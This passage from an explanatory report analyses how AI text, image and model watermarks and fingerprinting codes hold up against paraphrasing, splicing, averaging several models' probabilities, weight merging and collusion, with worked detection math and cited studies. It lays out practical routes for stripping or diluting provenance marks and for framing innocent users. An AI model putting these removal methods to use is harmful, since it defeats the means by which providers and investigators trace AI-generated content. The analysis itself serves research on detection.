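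Better models don't help with every premise. They cannot provide a general test of whether two programs behave identically, or create alternatives when a prompt has only one good answer.

### How much survives in practice

Tests published in 2026 give an idea of how much of a mark ordinary rewriting leaves. In each row of this table, another language model rewrote the marked text, and the detector's false-positive rate was about 1%:

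| Source | Mark | Share still detected |
|---|---|---|
| *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) | A mark for mixture-of-experts models, on OLMoE | 35% |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | The same mark, on DeepSeek | 57% |
| *OpenStamp* | Green list trained into the model's weights | 60% |
| *OpenStamp* | SIR | 75–76% |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec* | Green list, on three models | 12–33% |

The *MarkSec* row covers only texts that the detector had recognised before the rewrite. SIR does better than the green list in *OpenStamp*'s tests, as expected if the paraphrases were incomplete. *WoE Wrote It?* also measured how similar the paraphrases were to the originals, on a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1. The paraphrases scored 0.63, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13. So the rewriting removed much of the mark but kept far more of the original than its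 topic.

*MarkSec* compared five removal methods on six marks, including SynthID, and used an automatic judge to check the quality of the results. Plain rewriting by a language model both removed the green-list mark and passed the quality check in 57% to 78% of cases. On news-style web text, it also did better on average than the more specialised methods against each of the six marks. A user therefore has a good chance of removing a mark without knowing how it works.

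These rates are far higher than the 10.5% in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. *MarkSec* had no human reviewers, which may explain part of the difference, because people rejected most of the successful attacks in the earlier study. But the two studies also used different texts, thresholds and rewriting methods, so their results don't establish how often a careful reader would accept the rewritten text.

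*LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized* (2026) describes training a model to write text that detectors can recognise more easily. Paraphrasing lowered the AUROC for this model by only 1.2 percentage points, compared with as much as 49.2 points for watermarks. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the model learned habits of style and sentence structure that the paraphrasing tool left in place. Such habits could help detect AI-written text but not trace it.

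Even the better survival rates are too low to support accusations. On the same bell-curve assumption as for OpenAI's detector, SIR's 75% detection at a 1% false-positive rate would fall to about 0.1% at a false-positive rate of one in a billion. Tracing would be harder, because a billion accounts require an error rate of one in $10^{15}$ per key, and at that rate the tracer would identify fewer than one paraphrase in a million. These figures are rough, since the bell-curve assumption is unreliable at such low error rates. A longer text would raise these rates of detection and tracing only if the paraphraser had left some of the original wording in place.

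## What happens when users combine the outputs of several providers?

Fingerprinting theory assumes that a single distributor hands out every copy and knows every codeword. People who use several chatbots get their text from companies that don't share a fingerprinting code, keys or a tracing algorithm. Suppose Alice uses provider X, Bob uses provider Y, and they publish a blend. Each provider can test only for its own marks, so the other's text looks unmarked to its detector, and neither can combine the two sets of evidence.

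The marking assumption fails here because Alice can replace any passage with Y's text, even one that carries a hidden bit she could not have found. In Cohen and colleagues' scheme, each replacement erases a block. X needs no protection against collusion because Alice is its only user in the group, but it has to identify her from her share of the text alone.

The second source may also have no mark, and one such source is enough to break the marking assumption. Anyone can run an open-weight model without a watermark, and some commercial services also provide unmarked text, such as ChatGPT outside the EU (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*).

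### Splicing

The simplest way to combine outputs is to paste pieces together. Anthropic has warned that its detector may miss Claude's mark in text mixed with other writing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). How much mixing weakens detection depends on how the pieces are arranged.

Suppose X's model writes a 400-token text with a z-score of 12, which is about what Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green list would give at that length. The text has 320 green tokens, 120 more than expected by chance, and the standard deviation is 10. If only a third of the tokens come from X, scattered through the text in short runs, the surplus falls to 40. The detector still tests all 400 tokens, so the standard deviation stays at 10 and the z-score drops to 4.

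If X's third is a single passage of about 133 tokens, a test of that passage alone finds the same surplus of 40 with a standard deviation of only 5.8, for a z-score of 6.9. But X doesn't know where the passage begins or ends, so its detector has to test all 80,200 possible stretches of the text, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. Correcting for this raises the false-positive probability from about 2 in a trillion to 1.7 in 10 million, which is equivalent to a z-score of 5.1 on a single test.

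In general, if a share $f$ of the text comes from X, the z-score is $12f$ when the tokens are scattered and $12\sqrt{f}$ when they form one passage:

| X's share of the text | Scattered | One passage | One passage, corrected for 80,200 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| 1/3 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| 1/5 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1/10 | 1.2 | 3.8 | No evidence |

The correction is stricter than it needs to be, because overlapping stretches have similar scores. The scores in the scattered column, however, are too high, because a green list depends on the preceding token, so the first token after each join has the right colour only by chance. With runs of ten tokens, this lowers the z-score for a one-third share from 4 to 3.6. A mark that depends on the four preceding tokens would lose four tokens per run, and its score would fall to 2.4.

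A longer text can make up for the dilution. Restoring a z-score of 12 takes nine times as many tokens if X's third is scattered and three times as many if it is one passage. Tracing needs the extra length more than detection does, because the provider needs a z-score of about 7.9 to name one of a billion accounts, each with its own green-list key. Reaching that score takes about 1,600 tokens if X's third is scattered.

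The marks now in use are probably weaker than this example. *Watermarks Without Verification* tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models and detected the mark in 56% to 59% of 400-token prose passages, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, scattering a third of such a passage through other text would cut detection to about 7%. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 95% of whole 400-token passages, but the same calculation gives only 16% after the same splicing.

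### Adding up the detectors' scores

If all the sources are marked, splicing leaves several weak marks in the text. Suppose X, Y and Z each contribute a scattered third, and each company's detector gives a z-score of 4. The keys are independent, so the three scores would be independent for a human-written text. Adding them and dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ gives a combined z-score of 6.9, the same score X would get if its third were a single passage whose position it knew.

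Pooling scores can also make use of evidence that each company would discard on its own. Three scores of 3 each fall short of a threshold of 4, but their combined score is 5.2. The companies would have to share their scores to do this. *Watermarks Without Verification* reports that existing public interfaces give only a verdict, from which the combined score can't be calculated.

Pooling detector scores works best when the investigator has a good idea which models contributed. If an investigator adds the scores of 20 detectors and only three of the marks are present, the combined z-score is about 2.7, lower than each of the three individual scores. A high combined score shows only that AI models wrote part of the text, and does not identify a user.

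### Averaging the models' probabilities

A more technical user could combine the models' predictions before choosing each word. In *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) study a user who asks several watermarked models for their next-token probabilities, averages them, and draws the next token from the average. They reason that each provider's key pushes the probabilities in a direction unrelated to the others, so the pushes tend to cancel.

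Their theorem starts from a "consensus" distribution $p^*$, the probabilities on which the models would agree if they had no marks. Provider $i$ multiplies the probability of each token $v$ by $e^{\delta_i(v)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The premises are:

1. The perturbations are small: $\delta_i(v)$ is always between −1 and 1.
2. Different providers' perturbations are independent.
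3. Each $\delta_i(v)$ averages to zero, so no provider systematically favours particular tokens.
4. The variance of $\delta_i$ across the vocabulary, with likely tokens counting more, is at most $\eta^2$ on average.

Then, with probability at least $1-\beta$, the average $\bar{p}$ of $N$ models satisfies

$$\max_v |\bar{p}(v) - p^*(v)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2V/\beta)}{N}} + 2\eta^2,$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary.

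The proof bounds the two terms separately. For any token, the models' probabilities are independent numbers between 0 and 1, so their average converges to its expected value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$. That expected value can differ from $p^*$, because raising or lowering a token's score by the same amount changes its probability by different amounts. The perturbations average to zero, so the first-order effects cancel, leaving a second-order error of at most $2\eta^2$.

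Suppose a model without a watermark would choose one word 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. Under a green-list watermark with a boost of 2, the likelier word's probability, averaged over all colourings, is about 65%. Adding more providers with the same kind of mark would therefore bring the average closer to 65%, leaving an error of about five percentage points.

The theorem doesn't give a useful bound for three models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and $\beta = 5\%$, the first term is about 3.2, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 3,000 models. The bound is very conservative, so three models may do much better than it guarantees, but only an experiment can confirm this.

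### What happened with three models

Wu and colleagues tested six marks on three open-weight models of about 8 billion parameters. One model with one mark gave z-scores from about 5 to 304. When they averaged three models with independent marks, the highest score was 3.7. With five models, it was 2.2.

In a control experiment, three models carried the same mark, with its effect coordinated at every token. The z-scores stayed above 4 for every scheme, including 25 for Aaronson's method and 17 for one of Kuditipudi and colleagues' methods. Averaging therefore weakens marks that are unrelated to one another, but does not in itself destroy a mark.

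Drawing a token from the average of three models' distributions is the same as picking one of the models at random and drawing from its distribution. Averaging therefore splices the models' outputs one token at a time. Each provider's detector should find about a third of its usual surplus, so a z-score of 12 should fall to 4, and one of 304 only to about 100. The z-scores in the experiment fell much further, probably because the experiment used a protocol for recognising watermarked models by their responses to crafted prompts, whereas a provider's detector looks for its mark in a finished text.

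The researchers also ran detectors of that kind at a false-positive rate of 5%. They found the mark in 84% to 96% of texts from a single model, and in 11% to 43% after averaging five models. If averaging leaves each provider a fifth of its surplus, the bell-curve estimate is 13% to 17%, so some of the marks survived better than simple dilution would explain. Averaging makes accusations much harder, but "wash away" is too strong, because the mark remains in the text and is easier to detect in longer texts.

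The analogy with splicing also explains the theorem's rate. With $N$ providers, each detector's z-score falls to $1/N$ of its original value, but the pooled score falls only to $1/\sqrt{N}$ of that value. The total distance from the consensus also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, because the combined output still contains every provider's small push.

### Do the premises fit real providers?

The method as described needs next-token probabilities, and many closed providers withhold them or return only the few most likely tokens. A user can get around this by asking a randomly chosen model for each new token. Wu and colleagues compared their method with an older attack, ToBlend, which switches between models after a fixed number of tokens. ToBlend lowered the z-scores about as much but took about eight times as long, and its text scored 2.3 on a writing test, compared with 4.1 for ordinary marked text.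 Withholding probabilities therefore slows the attack and worsens the text but doesn't prevent it.

The experiment used models that anyone can download. A user who can average Llama, Qwen and Ministral on a private computer can more easily run any one of them without a mark. The attack would matter most for closed models with no unmarked equivalent, but the experiment didn't include any.

The premise of small perturbations fits some marks better than others. *MarkSec*, a comparison by Li and colleagues, distinguishes marks that change the model's scores, the resulting probabilities, or only how the software samples from them. The premise describes the first kind. A green list with a boost of 2 only just meets it, since adding 2 to the green tokens has the same effect as adding 1 to green and subtracting 1 from red.

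Keyed randomness, the method behind Claude's mark, doesn't meet the condition that perturbations be small. In the 70/30 example, the key sets one word's probability to 100% and the other's to zero, which is the largest possible perturbation.

The conclusion still holds for such marks, and the argument is shorter. If a mark is distortion-free, its average over keys is exactly the unmarked distribution, so the second-order error disappears and only the $1/\sqrt{N}$ term remains. In practice, the user may need only one model and no averaging. If the provider reports the probabilities from before the keyed sampling, they contain no mark, and the user can draw from them with ordinary random numbers.

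The theorem's perturbation also includes differences between the models. Real models often disagree about a word by far more than the premise allows, especially on facts, so the average may be a compromise between a good model and a worse one. On a set of mathematics problems, unmarked Ministral answered 83.7% correctly, and an average of three marked models built around it answered 81.5%. The drop was small, but the models were of similar size, and averaging a leading model with much weaker ones could reduce accuracy more.

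### When one model rewrites another's text

Many people combine providers without trying to hide anything. A writer may draft a report with ChatGPT and have Claude translate it, and some software passes a document between agents that run on different models.

A full translation replaces every word, so the translating provider's mark replaces the first provider's. Anthropic says its key cannot be used to tell whether another company's AI wrote a text. If Claude translated another model's text, a detector would correctly report that Claude was involved but would find no trace of the original model. If the marks identified users, a tracer would find the account that requested the translation instead of the one that generated the original.

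When one provider's model partly rewrites another's text, both marks can be present. Suppose a text from X has a z-score of 12, and Y's model, with an equally strong mark, replaces 40% of it in long stretches. X's score falls to about 7.2 and Y's rises to about 4.8, because each word reflects the choice of only one model. If three other models instead rewrite X's original text in turn, each replacing a random half, X keeps an eighth of the words and a score of about 1.5, while the last model scores about 6, so the latest editor is the easiest to identify.

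Positive results for both X's and Y's watermarks don't show how each model contributed to the text. X's model could have written a draft that Y's model edited, or a person could have pasted together two separate answers. *Watermarks Without Verification* says it is an open question how to check text that has passed through several providers' models. If the rewriting model adds no watermark, a full paraphrase leaves little or nothing to detect.

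### A mark that all providers share

Wu and colleagues conclude that reliable detection in a competitive market requires providers to standardise their watermark keys. If participating providers shared one mark, a blend of their text would keep its z-score of 12, because every piece would contribute to the same total.

Using the same method and key would not be enough if the models split text into different tokens. The word "watermark" is one token for Qwen2.5, two for Pythia and three for TinyLlama, so a rule based on tokens gives different results for the same text. In *ByteMark*, Wang and Li (2026) tested detectors with the right and wrong tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Detectors for the green list and SynthID found almost every marked text at a false-positive rate of 1% with the right tokenizer, but fewer than 2% of marked texts with the wrong one. Trying six tokenizers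 in turn raised the false-positive rate from 1% to about 5.8%.

ByteMark avoids tokens by using bytes, the numbers in which computers store text. A published text has the same bytes whichever model wrote it. At each step, the provider's software works as follows:

1. For every candidate token, feed each of its bytes, together with the few bytes before it, into a shared keyed function that returns a number between 0 and 1.
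2. Average these numbers over the token's bytes.
3. Boost the tokens with the highest averages, and sample as usual.

The detector computes the same numbers from the finished text, counting each repeated sequence only once. In text written without the key, the numbers average 0.5. An average of 0.55 over 1,000 distinct sequences gives a z-score of about 5.5.

Wang and Li report detection rates of 99.3% to 99.6% on three datasets, at a false-positive rate of 1%. They also had three small models (1.4 to 3 billion parameters) write successive parts of a text, and the signal stayed level across both handovers. The basic advantage should carry over to larger models. When participating models rewrote marked text, the detector could still separate the results from human writing, because the rewriting model had added the mark again.

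Unlike today's marks, a shared mark would show that some participating model was involved, but not which one. Providers could add a second mark of their own, but each mark would then have fewer words to work with. Tracing text to a customer would require more cooperation. In principle, the companies could all use Cohen and colleagues' scheme with one set of keys and give every customer a different codeword. Alice and Bob would then be an ordinary coalition of two. But the companies would need a joint system for assigning codewords, and an investigator could search the customers of every participating company at once.

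The shared key is the main weakness. Every provider needs it to mark text, and Wang and Li acknowledge that a leak would expose every participant's watermark. If each of the roughly 190 signatories of the EU's Code of Practice held the key and had a 1% chance of leaking it each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 85%. If only six companies held it, the chance would be about 6%, but the scheme would not cover text from anyone else. With a public-key code, a leak would not expose the detector, but anyone who obtained the marking key could put the mark on human writing.

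Competition is another obstacle. Rivals would have to agree on how strong the mark should be and trust one another's security. They might also lose customers to companies that stayed out. *Watermarks Without Verification* mentions business press reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions in protest after Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026.

Providers had not set up a shared text mark by September 2026. *Watermarks Without Verification* reports that each provider that marked its text used its own scheme and keys, and that there was no common interface for detection. European efforts have focused on the detectors. The European Commission's *First draft of the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2025) invited views on shared verifiers, and CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content* notes that the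 draft also encouraged work on shared forensic detectors. The Commission plans task forces in which signatories will exchange practices. The final Code requires a common solution by February 2027. This would help people find the right detector, but it would not strengthen a diluted mark unless the detectors also shared their scores.

Such pooling seems a more realistic first step than a shared key. Each company could keep its key secret and send only a score to a common service. A leak would expose only one provider's mark, and a company could change its method without asking the others. However, pooling gives a weaker signal than a shared mark would, with a z-score of 6.9 instead of 12 in the three-provider example.

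Neither approach covers open-weight models whose users leave out the mark. The software that samples each token runs on the user's own computer, so a developer's promise to mark text doesn't bind the user. If two thirds of a 400-token text comes from such a model, scattered among marked text, even the shared mark's z-score falls from 12 to 4. A shared mark would help most with people who use several commercial models and aren't trying to hide it, since someone who wants to avoid detection needs only one capable model outside the scheme.

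## Do the same limits hold for images and for copies of a model?

Colluders have to choose one word or another at each point in a text, but with images they can also average their copies pixel by pixel. The average looks at least as good as a single copy because it is closer to the unmarked original than any of the marked copies.

The averaging attack requires several differently marked copies of the same picture, such as those a photo agency sends to its customers. It is less of a threat to image generators, because two accounts that ask for the same scene usually get different pictures. The threat returns when a company hands out copies of the generator itself, because a model's weights are also numbers that users can average.

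### What averaging does to a mark

The original picture can be written as a long list of numbers, $h$. The owner gives user $i$ the copy $h + w_i$, where $w_i$ is a faint pattern. Suppose every pattern has length 1 and any two are at right angles, so their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is zero. To trace a leaked copy, the owner subtracts $h$ and takes the inner product of the remainder with each user's pattern. An unaltered copy scores 1 for the user who received it and 0 for everyone else.

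If $c$ colluders average their copies, they get

$$h + \frac{1}{c}\,(w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_c).$$

Each colluder's score falls to $1/c$. The squared lengths of patterns at right angles add up, so the remainder has squared length $c \times 1/c^2 = 1/c$ and length $1/\sqrt{c}$. If the owner rescales the remainder to length 1, each colluder's score rises to $1/\sqrt{c}$. With ten colluders, each score rises from 0.1 to 0.32. Rescaling amplifies any noise by the same factor, so it helps only if the remainder consists mostly of marks.

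In this model, colluders can change every pixel, including those that are identical in all their copies, so the marking assumption does not apply. The only constraint is that the picture must still look good.

### The limit for added signals

In 1999, Funda Ergun, Joe Kilian and Ravi Kumar proved in *A Note on the Limits of Collusion-Resistant Watermarks* that enough colluders can use this freedom to defeat any mark of this kind. In their model, a document is a list of $n$ numbers, the marked copies must stay close to the original, and the colluders' version must stay about as close. The colluders average their copies and add random noise. If there are on the order of $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ colluders, the owner cannot reliably name one of them and also keep false accusations rare. The attack works against any patterns and tracing algorithm, and the colluders need to know very little about either.

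A rough calculation for patterns at right angles explains the square root. Suppose the colluders add noise as strong as one mark. It has length 1 spread over $n$ directions, so it changes any one user's score by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A colluder's score of $1/c$ is therefore $\sqrt{n}/c$ standard deviations above zero. The luckiest of $N$ innocent users will be about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above zero, so the colluders stand out only if

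$$n > 2c^2 \ln N.$$

For a picture with a million usable numbers and a billion users, that allows about 155 colluders.

Huang and Moulin's capacity result for hidden bits also gives a length of about $2c^2\ln N$. The factor of 2 matches only because of the noise level chosen here, but the $c^2$ appears in both cases because each colluder's share of the evidence shrinks as $1/c$ while the noise stays the same.

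Averaging has the opposite effect when many different pictures carry the same mark. The pictures blur together while the shared pattern remains visible, so an attacker can estimate the pattern and subtract it.

### Anti-collusion codes

If each user's pattern is at right angles to all the others, there can be only one user per direction. In 2003, Trappe, Wu, Wang and Liu introduced codes that support more users by giving each one a different combination of patterns.

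A small example uses nine patterns arranged in a 3 × 3 grid. The grid has 12 lines of three: three rows, three columns and six diagonals, including those that wrap around the edges. The owner assigns each of 12 users a different line and puts every pattern except the three on that line into the user's copy. If two users average their copies, the patterns outside both their lines keep their full strength, and the others are weaker or absent. Any other line crosses each of these two at most once, so at least one of its three patterns is at full strength. The user assigned to that line can't have taken part, because their copy lacks that pattern. The owner can therefore identify both colluders using only nine patterns for 12 users. Three colluders can defeat this code, because averaging the copies of the users assigned to the three rows weakens all nine patterns.

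This is consistent with the earlier proof that no binary code for three or more users can trace two colluders with certainty, because that proof lets the colluders choose each bit separately, which they need for a majority vote. Averaging blends whole codewords, and the strength of each pattern shows what share of the colluders had it.

Jiang, Wen and Cheng (2025), in *On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting*, use these shares to trace larger groups. In their example, five users share four patterns, and users 1, 2 and 3 collude:

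| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Pattern 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| User 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| User 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| User 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of users 1–3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The owner knows that there are at most three colluders and reasons as follows:

1. A strength of 1/3 is possible only with three colluders.
2. Pattern 1 is absent, which clears user 4.
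3. Among the remaining users, only user 3 has pattern 4, so user 3 is guilty.
4. Subtracting user 3's share leaves the average of the other two colluders: 0, 1, 1/2, 0.
5. Pattern 2 is now at full strength, which clears user 5. Users 1 and 2 are the only ones left, so they are the other two colluders.

Frameproof codes are also more useful against averaging. In the earlier four-user example, where each codeword has a single 1, two colluders could escape by publishing 0000. If they average their copies instead, both their patterns remain at half strength.

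Jiang and colleagues prove that their codes identify every member of a coalition up to the planned size. The proof assumes that the colluders combine their copies in equal shares and that the owner measures the pattern strengths exactly. With enough noise, the owner could mistake 1/3 for 1/2 and get the size of the coalition wrong. In the example, user 5's copy contains no patterns, so the owner would trace any unmarked picture to user 5. A real system would have to leave that codeword out.

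### VectorMark

*Beyond Bit Matching* tests the geometric approach on real pictures with a system called VectorMark, which gives each user a random list of 1,024 numbers. Two such lists are almost at right angles, so the system can support far more than 1,024 users. One neural network hides the list in a picture and another reads it back. Both are trained partly on averaged pictures, so the second network learns to return the average of the colluders' lists. The owner rescales this average, compares it with every registered user's list and names everyone whose similarity score exceeds a threshold.

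The threshold controls false accusations. If a picture has nothing to do with a user, the score should behave like the inner product of two random directions, which has a known distribution. The researchers allowed a 1% chance of accusing anyone falsely per picture. With a million users, that is one in 100 million per user, which gives a threshold of 0.174. They averaged copies of 2,000 test pictures, with these results:

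| Colluders | Average share of colluders named | All colluders named and nobody else | Someone falsely accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 98.0% | 1.1% |
| 15 | 93.6% | 52.1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 68.5% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

With 20 colluders, the owner identifies about 14 of them on average but almost never all 20. Even with only 1,000 registered users, the system identifies exactly the right 20 people in 53% of trials.

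Much of this success comes from keeping the strength of each reading. When the researchers rounded every reading to 0 or 1 before matching, exact identification of ten colluders fell from 97% to 62%. They also tested nine older systems that hide 30 to 100 bits in a picture, and none could identify all the members of a group of five.

In the ideal case, a colluder's score of $1/\sqrt{c}$ stays above 0.174 for up to 32 colluders. Real scores are lower, averaging 0.285 instead of 0.316 for ten colluders, and any colluder whose score falls below 0.174 escapes. *Beyond Bit Matching* gives the ideal limit as roughly $D/(2\ln(N/\delta))$ colluders, where $D$ is the length of the list and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a false accusation. This limit grows in proportion to $D$, whereas Ergun, Kilian and Kumar's limit grows only with the square root of the document's length.

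The two results differ because the VectorMark formula assumes that colluders average their copies and add no noise. If they added noise as strong as one mark to the 1,024 directions that the system reads, each colluder's expected score would fall to about $1/\sqrt{c + c^2}$, and six colluders would be enough to bring it below the threshold. But they would need to know those directions, because noise spread evenly over all 786,432 values in a 512 × 512 colour picture would mostly fall outside them.

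The researchers tried a more practical attack, in which ten colluders use the differences between their copies to estimate the marks and subtract them. The attack cut exact identification from 98% to 70% at a quarter of full strength and to 8% at half strength, but it damaged the picture more as the strength increased. An attacker can also have an image model regenerate the picture, much as a paraphraser rewrites a text. Lightly regenerating the average of five copies with Stable Diffusion left nothing to trace but changed the picture considerably.

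A 1% chance of accusing an innocent person is also high for a serious case. Reducing it to one in a million would raise the threshold to about 0.217. In a tenth of the trials with ten colluders, the lowest-scoring colluder was below 0.213, so at that threshold the owner would miss at least one colluder more than 10% of the time. The threshold would also depend on errors that occur once in a trillion comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that checking the distribution on a sample of unmarked pictures can't verify the rate of such rare errors.

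### Secret questions for a leaked model

A company that licenses its model may give licensees the weights. They can then leave out any mark that depends on sampling, so the owner has to put a mark in the weights to trace a leaked copy.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) do this in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* by training secret question-and-answer pairs into each copy. The questions look like ordinary requests. Each answer is a word that the model, before this training, found plausible but would rarely choose, with an average probability of 1.4%. The owner asks a suspicious service the questions and counts how many secret answers it returns. The researchers added 24,576 pairs to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama without significantly reducing its benchmark scores.

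Colluders can put each question to all their copies and compare the answers. If every pair belonged to only one copy, the one answer that differed would reveal the test, and they could suppress it. Nasery and colleagues therefore include each pair in each copy with a probability of 24.3%. When a suspect model gives a secret answer, every copy that contains the pair gets a point, and the owner accuses the holder of the copy with the most points.

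Their proof assumes that the service must give any answer on which all the colluders' copies agree, which is the marking assumption applied to answers. Three colluders all have a given pair with probability $0.243^3$, or 1.4%, so they share about 29 of the 2,048 pairs. Even if they refuse to answer whenever their copies disagree, each colluder scores 29 points from the shared pairs. An innocent licensee's copy would contain about 7 of those 29 pairs on average, and the highest score among 2,000 innocent licensees would be around 15.

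In the experiments, 2,048 copies were in circulation and three colluders tried four strategies, including the one the researchers calculated to be most effective. The owner almost always identified a colluder once there were more than 2,048 pairs, or about 500 per copy.

Larger groups are much harder to trace. Five colluders would share only about two of 2,048 pairs, and since the method always accuses somebody, the result would be close to a guess. Nasery and colleagues prove that

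$$O\!\left(2^K K^{K+1}\log(N/\delta)\right)$$

pairs are enough for $K$ colluders among $N$ copies, where $\delta$ is the chance of failure. Going from three colluders to five multiplies this bound by about 770. Under a $c^2$ law, the same change would multiply the length by 2.8.

The steep growth comes from using the same inclusion probability for every pair. A Tardos code varies the probability from pair to pair, so some pairs go to nearly every copy and even a large group of colluders shares them. With Laarhoven and de Weger's constant and a 1% risk of falsely accusing anyone, 24,576 pairs per copy would in theory be enough against 13 colluders among 2,048 licensees.

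Nasery and colleagues do not expect the steep growth to matter in practice, because running $K$ models for every question costs $K$ times as much. But colluders can avoid that cost by averaging their weights into a single model. It is much less clear that the merged model will give an answer that all the original copies agreed on.

### Merged models

*BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. A central server combines their updates and sends each participant a slightly different copy. The server also trains each copy to give secret labels to a set of test images. These labels follow a Tardos code that uses all the model's possible labels as symbols. If a copy leaks, the server can trace it by submitting the test images and reading the labels it returns.

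Under the marking assumption, a merged model would give each test image a label that at least one colluder's copy gives it. Merged neural networks don't necessarily do this. When the researchers averaged two ordinary marked models, the merged model still did its main task well but lost most of the secret labels. To fix this, they have the server average pairs of copies during training and train the merged model to keep one of the two labels.

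The test used 20 participants, 250 test images and 100 random coalitions of each size. At the end of training, the tracer missed no pair of colluders in either of the two main settings. With groups of five colluders, it missed none for one model but 54% for the other.

A participant could also leak an earlier version of the model. In one setting, a version from a sixth of the way through training was already 68.9% accurate, compared with 70.2% at the end. When the server used its final test images, it missed 72% of pairs who merged their copies of that early version, because it had kept adjusting the images. It missed only 8% with the images from the same stage of training, so the server should keep its old sets of images.

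These detection rates are measurements, and no theorem guarantees that a merged model will satisfy the marking assumption. A proven bound limits the chance of falsely accusing each participant, with a target of one in a million, but it holds only if the test images are independent of the labels. Adjusting the images to fit the labels may break that condition.

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* instead reads the mark directly from the leaked weights. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The owner prepares a set of small weight changes that redirect this routing when a secret trigger phrase appears, and adds a different combination to each licensee's copy. By default, a codeword has 16 positions with four possible symbols each.

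When colluders average their weights, the owner can measure what fraction of them had each symbol, as in Jiang and colleagues' example. The table gives the largest coalitions, among the sizes tested, whose members the owner could all identify in every trial:

| Licensees | 16 positions, 4 symbols | 12 positions, 16 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 20 |

These codewords are far shorter than Tardos's because exact fractions carry much more information than single bits. The owner can't distinguish two coalitions that produce the same fractions, which limits the size of coalition the codewords can handle. A counting argument shows that with 10,000 licensees and the default codewords, some coalitions of 15 can't be identified. The experiments succeeded with five colluders but not with eight, the next size tested. They covered only plain averaging, so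 they don't show what would happen if colluders also added noise or took different layers from different copies. The owner would also need the leaked weights, which a thief who only runs an online service would not publish.

### Making merged models useless

*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to prevent merging rather than trace it. The method adds a small module to the part of an image generator that produces the final pixels. The module's settings put a 48-bit fingerprint into every picture, and the owner can read the bits with more than 99.5% accuracy if nobody has merged the model.

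Before sending out a copy, the owner reorders the module's internal channels, rescales its weights and flips some of their signs, differently for each user. The changes cancel out within a copy. Suppose one copy multiplies a value by 2 and then by 3, while another multiplies it by −2 and then by −3. Both multiply it by 6. But if two users average the weights at each step, both averages are 0, and the merged model loses the value.

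Fei and colleagues prove that these changes leave each separate copy's output the same, but their evidence that merging damages the models is experimental. Merging two copies of Stable Diffusion 2 raised the FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, from 23 to 79.

Colluders could try to undo the changes by matching up the channels of their copies before averaging them. The mixture-of-experts scheme uses similar matching to recover its mark after someone has rearranged a model's weights, although the model's owner has the original for comparison.

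Colluders might also avoid merging the weights. They could generate one picture in the model's internal form, use each copy to turn it into pixels, and average the results, which would be nearly identical pictures with different fingerprints. Anti-merging protection would not prevent this because each copy would work normally, so the owner would again need a mark in the pictures that survives averaging.

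## Can colluders make a mark accuse an innocent person?

Colluders may want more than to escape. They may want somebody else to take the blame. An innocent user can face an accusation in three main ways, and a fingerprinting code protects against only some of them:

| What happened | Example | Does the code's guarantee cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance match | An innocent user's codeword happens to resemble the leaked one | Yes, up to the chosen error rate |
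| Forged mark | Someone puts Alice's mark on text that the model never wrote for her | Only if colluders can't write hidden bits that none of them holds |
| Altered text | Someone changes the meaning of text that the model did write for Alice | No |

Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues (2010) write in *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* that a blended copy should not implicate anyone innocent. This guarantee covers deliberate attempts to frame someone by blending.

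This protection depends on keeping users' codewords secret from the colluders. When a code is made by fair coin tosses, ten colluders can change almost every bit, so they could closely match any user's codeword if they knew it.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the protection against false accusation extends to generated text, assuming colluders can't query the tracer, whose output depends on all the keys.

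Many marks that carry an account number have no proof that colluders can't frame an innocent person. *Pin It on Anyone* (2026) reports that attackers can use outputs from several accounts to make some user-identifying text marks point to an identity they choose. Ordinary robustness tests would not reveal this weakness, because they measure how often a detector recovers the right account after someone edits a text.

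Framing can also happen by accident. When Liu and colleagues averaged personalised audio recordings, the result often decoded to a codeword that belonged to none of the colluders. The more codewords the company has assigned, the more likely it is that this one belongs to an innocent customer. There are 65,536 possible 16-bit codewords, so a random wrong one belongs to a customer 1.5% of the time if the company has assigned 1,000, and 92% of the time if it has assigned 60,000. Leaving most codewords unused is therefore an easy way to make accidental framing less likely, but it doesn't stop someone who aims for a particular codeword.

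### The word "not"

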